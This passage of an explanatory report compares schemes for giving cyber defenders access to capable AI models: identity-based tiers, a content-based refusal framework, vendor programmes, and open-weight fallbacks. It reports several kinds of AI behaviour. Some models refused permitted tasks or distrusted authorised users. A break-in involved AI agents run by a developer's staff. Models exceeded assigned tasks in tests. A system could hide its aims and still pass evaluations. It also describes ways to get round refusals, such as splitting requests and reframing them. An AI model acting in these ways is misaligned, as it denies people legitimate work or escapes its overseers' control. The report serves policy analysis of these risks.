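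In Wybitul's biology example, basic knowledge is open to everyone. A protocol for editing genes requires an identity check, which costs less than $2 per user. Details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. If an answer's classification is uncertain, the system might give the answer but keep a fuller log, or send it for review first.

The system would refuse ambiguous requests by default, so that people who split a dangerous question into harmless-looking parts would need credentials for the parts too. A more modest version would offer verification only where the model would otherwise refuse. Legitimate users would then lose nothing and some would gain, provided few attackers could pass the checks.

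Wybitul estimates that even a crude system requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries to a general assistant. The burden would be uneven, since most people would never notice the system, while a virologist might need verification for nearly every question. The proposal is untested and needs a classifier that can sort answers accurately.

### Judging the request by its content

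The AI security company Irregular starts from the request. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, rate each request on five properties and ignore what the user claims to want it for:

- Offensive action contribution: how much of an attack the model would carry out by complying.
- Offensive risk: how much harm that attack could do.
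- Technical complexity: how much expertise the answer supplies.
- Defensive benefit: how much the answer could improve somebody's security.
- Expected frequency: how often legitimate users ask for such things.

The researchers ignore a request's stated purpose because models respond to it inconsistently. Three leading models refused a request to collect stored passwords and delete the logs, but complied when the same request had a different introduction.

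The framework leaves open how strict a policy should be. One sample policy, which the researchers call highly restrictive, allows a request only if its offensive risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate. Other sample policies use all five properties and allow more requests.

Human experts assigned the ratings and sometimes disagreed. A developer would still have to train a system to assign them automatically. The framework rates each request on its own, so an attacker can split an attack into parts that each look harmless. Linder and colleagues recommend separate controls that cover multiple requests, and suggest combining the ratings with levels of user verification.

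### One captured program, three requests

Suppose the hospital's analyst submits the malicious program and makes three requests in turn. The table gives a rough judgement of how each scheme would treat them. Wybitul's examples are all from biology, so the second column is an extrapolation.

| Request | Access controls | Irregular's framework, restrictive policy | Anthropic's programme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
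| List the accounts the program touched | Open to everyone | Allow: low risk, significant benefit | Defense Access |
| Explain how it got in | Identity check | Probably refuse: moderate risk | Defense Access |
| Write an altered version to test the repair | Professional credentials | Refuse: the model would do the main work of an attack | Probably Red Team Access |

A developer could allow the first request based on its content alone, without checking anyone's identity. The same would have been true of Hugging Face's list of credentials. Irregular's approach would also stop models from treating the words "I am authorised" as suspicious, as they seem to have done at the student competition.

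Knowing who is asking helps most with the second request, because Irregular's framework would by design treat the analyst and an attacker alike if they asked the same question. Access controls could allow the model to help the analyst and refuse the attacker, unless the attacker had stolen an approved account.

The third request is the hardest to classify, because a proper test of the repair is also a new attack. The hospital could avoid handling the attack by using a service that runs the test. One such service is OpenAI's Daybreak Red Team, which is still in early access. It checks whether a patch blocks the exploit, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (2026). It works in isolated environments, and OpenAI limits which applications its agents can reach.

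### Small hospitals and foreign defenders

A rural hospital with two IT staff may qualify for the same access tier as a large bank but never apply because, unlike the bank, it can't spare someone to apply for access and then use it.

OpenAI's main response has been to commit $1 billion of subsidised access over six months to water and electricity suppliers, local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* points out that this is credit for OpenAI's own products. It comes with training and technical support, but recipients still need staff to read the findings and install the fixes. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* says that applying guarantees neither eligibility nor access to a model.

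A small organisation may benefit more from a partner than from direct access to the models. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes an arrangement in which approved security companies use the restricted models on their customers' behalf without handing over the models. A hospital, for example, can get this help without being vetted, but it has to be able to pay the company.

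The subsidies started in the United States. Elsewhere, access has gone mostly to American allies and partners. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO, the EU's cybersecurity agency, national agencies in France, Germany and Poland, and a Ukrainian ministry. In India, only a few undisclosed organisations had access to Mythos Preview in June, according to Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model*. Anthropic reviews applicants for its highest tier with the US government, so a power company in a country on bad terms with Washington probably has little chance of approval. Excluding it may be sensible if the worry is espionage, but an unaligned adversary could attack that company as easily as any other, and then use the company's machines against everyone else.

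### Emergencies and stolen accounts

Anthropic aims to answer applications for Defense Access within a few days. Reviews for Red Team Access may take a few weeks, though qualifying organisations get Defense Access in the meantime. Those times are reasonable for a company planning next year's security but too slow for a hospital that has just discovered an intruder in its network.

An organisation could apply for access early, or have a contract with an approved partner that can start immediately. This should work for a single break-in. If an AI adversary attacked thousands of organisations in one weekend, the partners would run out of people, and the organisations that had never applied would all apply at once. A developer could prepare an emergency procedure that grants limited access first and checks the paperwork afterwards, but attackers would then have a reason to fake emergencies.

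Attackers also have a reason to steal approved accounts. The hardware keys, monitoring and approved network addresses in the table make a stolen password less useful, though an intruder who already controls a hospital's computers might be able to work from one of its approved addresses. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says the checks are not expected to prevent all misuse. An attacker who takes over a Defense Access account gains help mainly with analysis, while a Red account would provide a model that can write exploits. Broad access to the lower tier is therefore much less risky than broad access to the higher one.

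To monitor for misuse, Anthropic generally has to retain what customers send, which for a hospital could include patients' details and working passwords. It expected to let eligible companies keep this data in cloud storage they control from October. Until then, it let organisations already approved to use certain models without data retention do the same in the programme.

### Power over who may defend

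Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that selective access gives AI companies a new kind of power, because they help decide which defenders can use the best tools. In April, OpenAI wrote that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and promised objective criteria and automated checks. Those would limit favouritism, but OpenAI would still write the criteria. It also sells its own security products, so it has a commercial interest in which security firms get its best models and on what terms.

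A defender that relies on one provider can lose access for reasons unrelated to its conduct, such as June's export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A new version may also refuse work that the old one accepted, as GPT-6.2 Astra did with some permitted tasks. Using two providers protects against a decision by one company but not against a government order that covers both.

### Keeping an open-weight model ready

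An organisation that has downloaded an open-weight model can use it without getting anyone's approval or sending data to another company, and no provider can take it away. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 showed that this can work during an incident.

To have a useful fallback, the hospital needs a computer that can run the model and a person who knows how to use it. That person should test the model on programs captured in past attacks to find out where it refuses or makes mistakes. The computer should be separate from the main network, or the intruder may disable it along with everything else. Few hospitals could manage this alone. A health service or regional security centre could run one copy for all its hospitals, though it would need enough capacity for many attacks at once.

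The main weakness of this fallback is that attackers can have the same model. Some researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models without guardrails, according to TechCrunch reporting cited by The Vanguard USA. Defenders can remove that disadvantage by using such a model themselves, but it won't help them match an adversary as capable as GPT-6 Cyber. The fallback also depends on someone continuing to publish good models that contain the relevant knowledge. If every open-weight developer filtered that knowledge out, hospitals would still have a reliable copy of a model, but it couldn't help them.

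### Specialist models

A developer could give defenders a model built for their work instead of a general model with fewer restrictions. OpenAI's cyber models are built this way, but they are also the company's most permissive models for attack. They also haven't always outperformed its general models. GPT-5.6-Cyber scored below the general GPT-5.6 Sol in a test of finding and reporting flaws. OpenAI attributes the lower score to shorter, less detailed reports. But it says GPT-6 Cyber beats GPT-6 Astra on most cyber tasks, even when Astra doesn't refuse.

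A specialist model with only defensive skills would be much safer to hand out. This looks feasible for recognising known malware, writing patches and tightening settings, none of which needs much attack skill. OpenAI's Defense Factory comes close to such a tool. It takes flaws that other tools have found, traces them through the code and proposes repairs, which engineers then review. However, it runs on general models, so it is defensive because of the job OpenAI gives it, not because it lacks attack skills. Nobody can build a purely defensive specialist for finding unknown flaws, because an attacker could use the same findings.

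### What vetting cannot settle

All these checks vet the user, so even a perfectly vetted hospital can be running a model that isn't aligned. In August OpenAI delayed Astra because of its cyber capability and, three days later, released GPT-5.6-Cyber to vetted users. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* explains that both decisions fit the Preparedness Framework because the framework governs how capable a model is, not who uses it.

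The break-in at Hugging Face involved no malicious user. OpenAI's own staff were running the agents, and no trusted access programme would have excluded those staff. OpenAI accepts that models with reduced safeguards carry risks from misalignment as well as misuse. Trusted access may increase the risk from misalignment while reducing the risk from misuse, because it puts the most skilled and least restricted models inside the networks of power companies and banks.

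OpenAI has tried to deal with this through training. In a test that tempted models to go beyond their assigned task, GPT-6 Cyber stayed within bounds 99.93% of the time, compared with 94.49% for GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to Business Today. This cut the failure rate from about one in 18 attempts to one in 1,400, a large improvement, but thousands of users could make 1,400 attempts very quickly. GPT-6 Cyber's training also included a simulation of the Hugging Face incident, so it may do better in similar tests than in situations nobody anticipated. A system deliberately hiding its aims would presumably pass these tests too.

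A developer who doubts a system's alignment therefore has a reason to leave the capability out altogether, but trusted access works only if the model has the capability. OpenAI can remove a classifier for one approved account and keep it for everyone else. To overcome a trained refusal, it had to train another model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, but the underlying knowledge was already present. If a developer has filtered a subject out of the training data, approving a user doesn't help, because the model doesn't know the answer.

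Putting the missing facts in the prompt may let the model recognise one new piece of malware, but probably won't give it the skill to investigate that malware. If prompting isn't enough, the developer has to train the model on the missing material. That was quick and cheap for the filtered protein models, but nobody has measured the cost for a leading general model.

A developer could train two models, one with the dangerous knowledge and one without. Wybitul considers this impractical if every category of knowledge needs its own model, and suggests storing each category in a separate module that only approved users could activate. This proposal is entirely theoretical. With either design, to give a vaccine laboratory access to hazardous biology, the developer must keep a system that contains that knowledge. The system could be stolen, and if it turned out to be misaligned, it would already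 have the knowledge.
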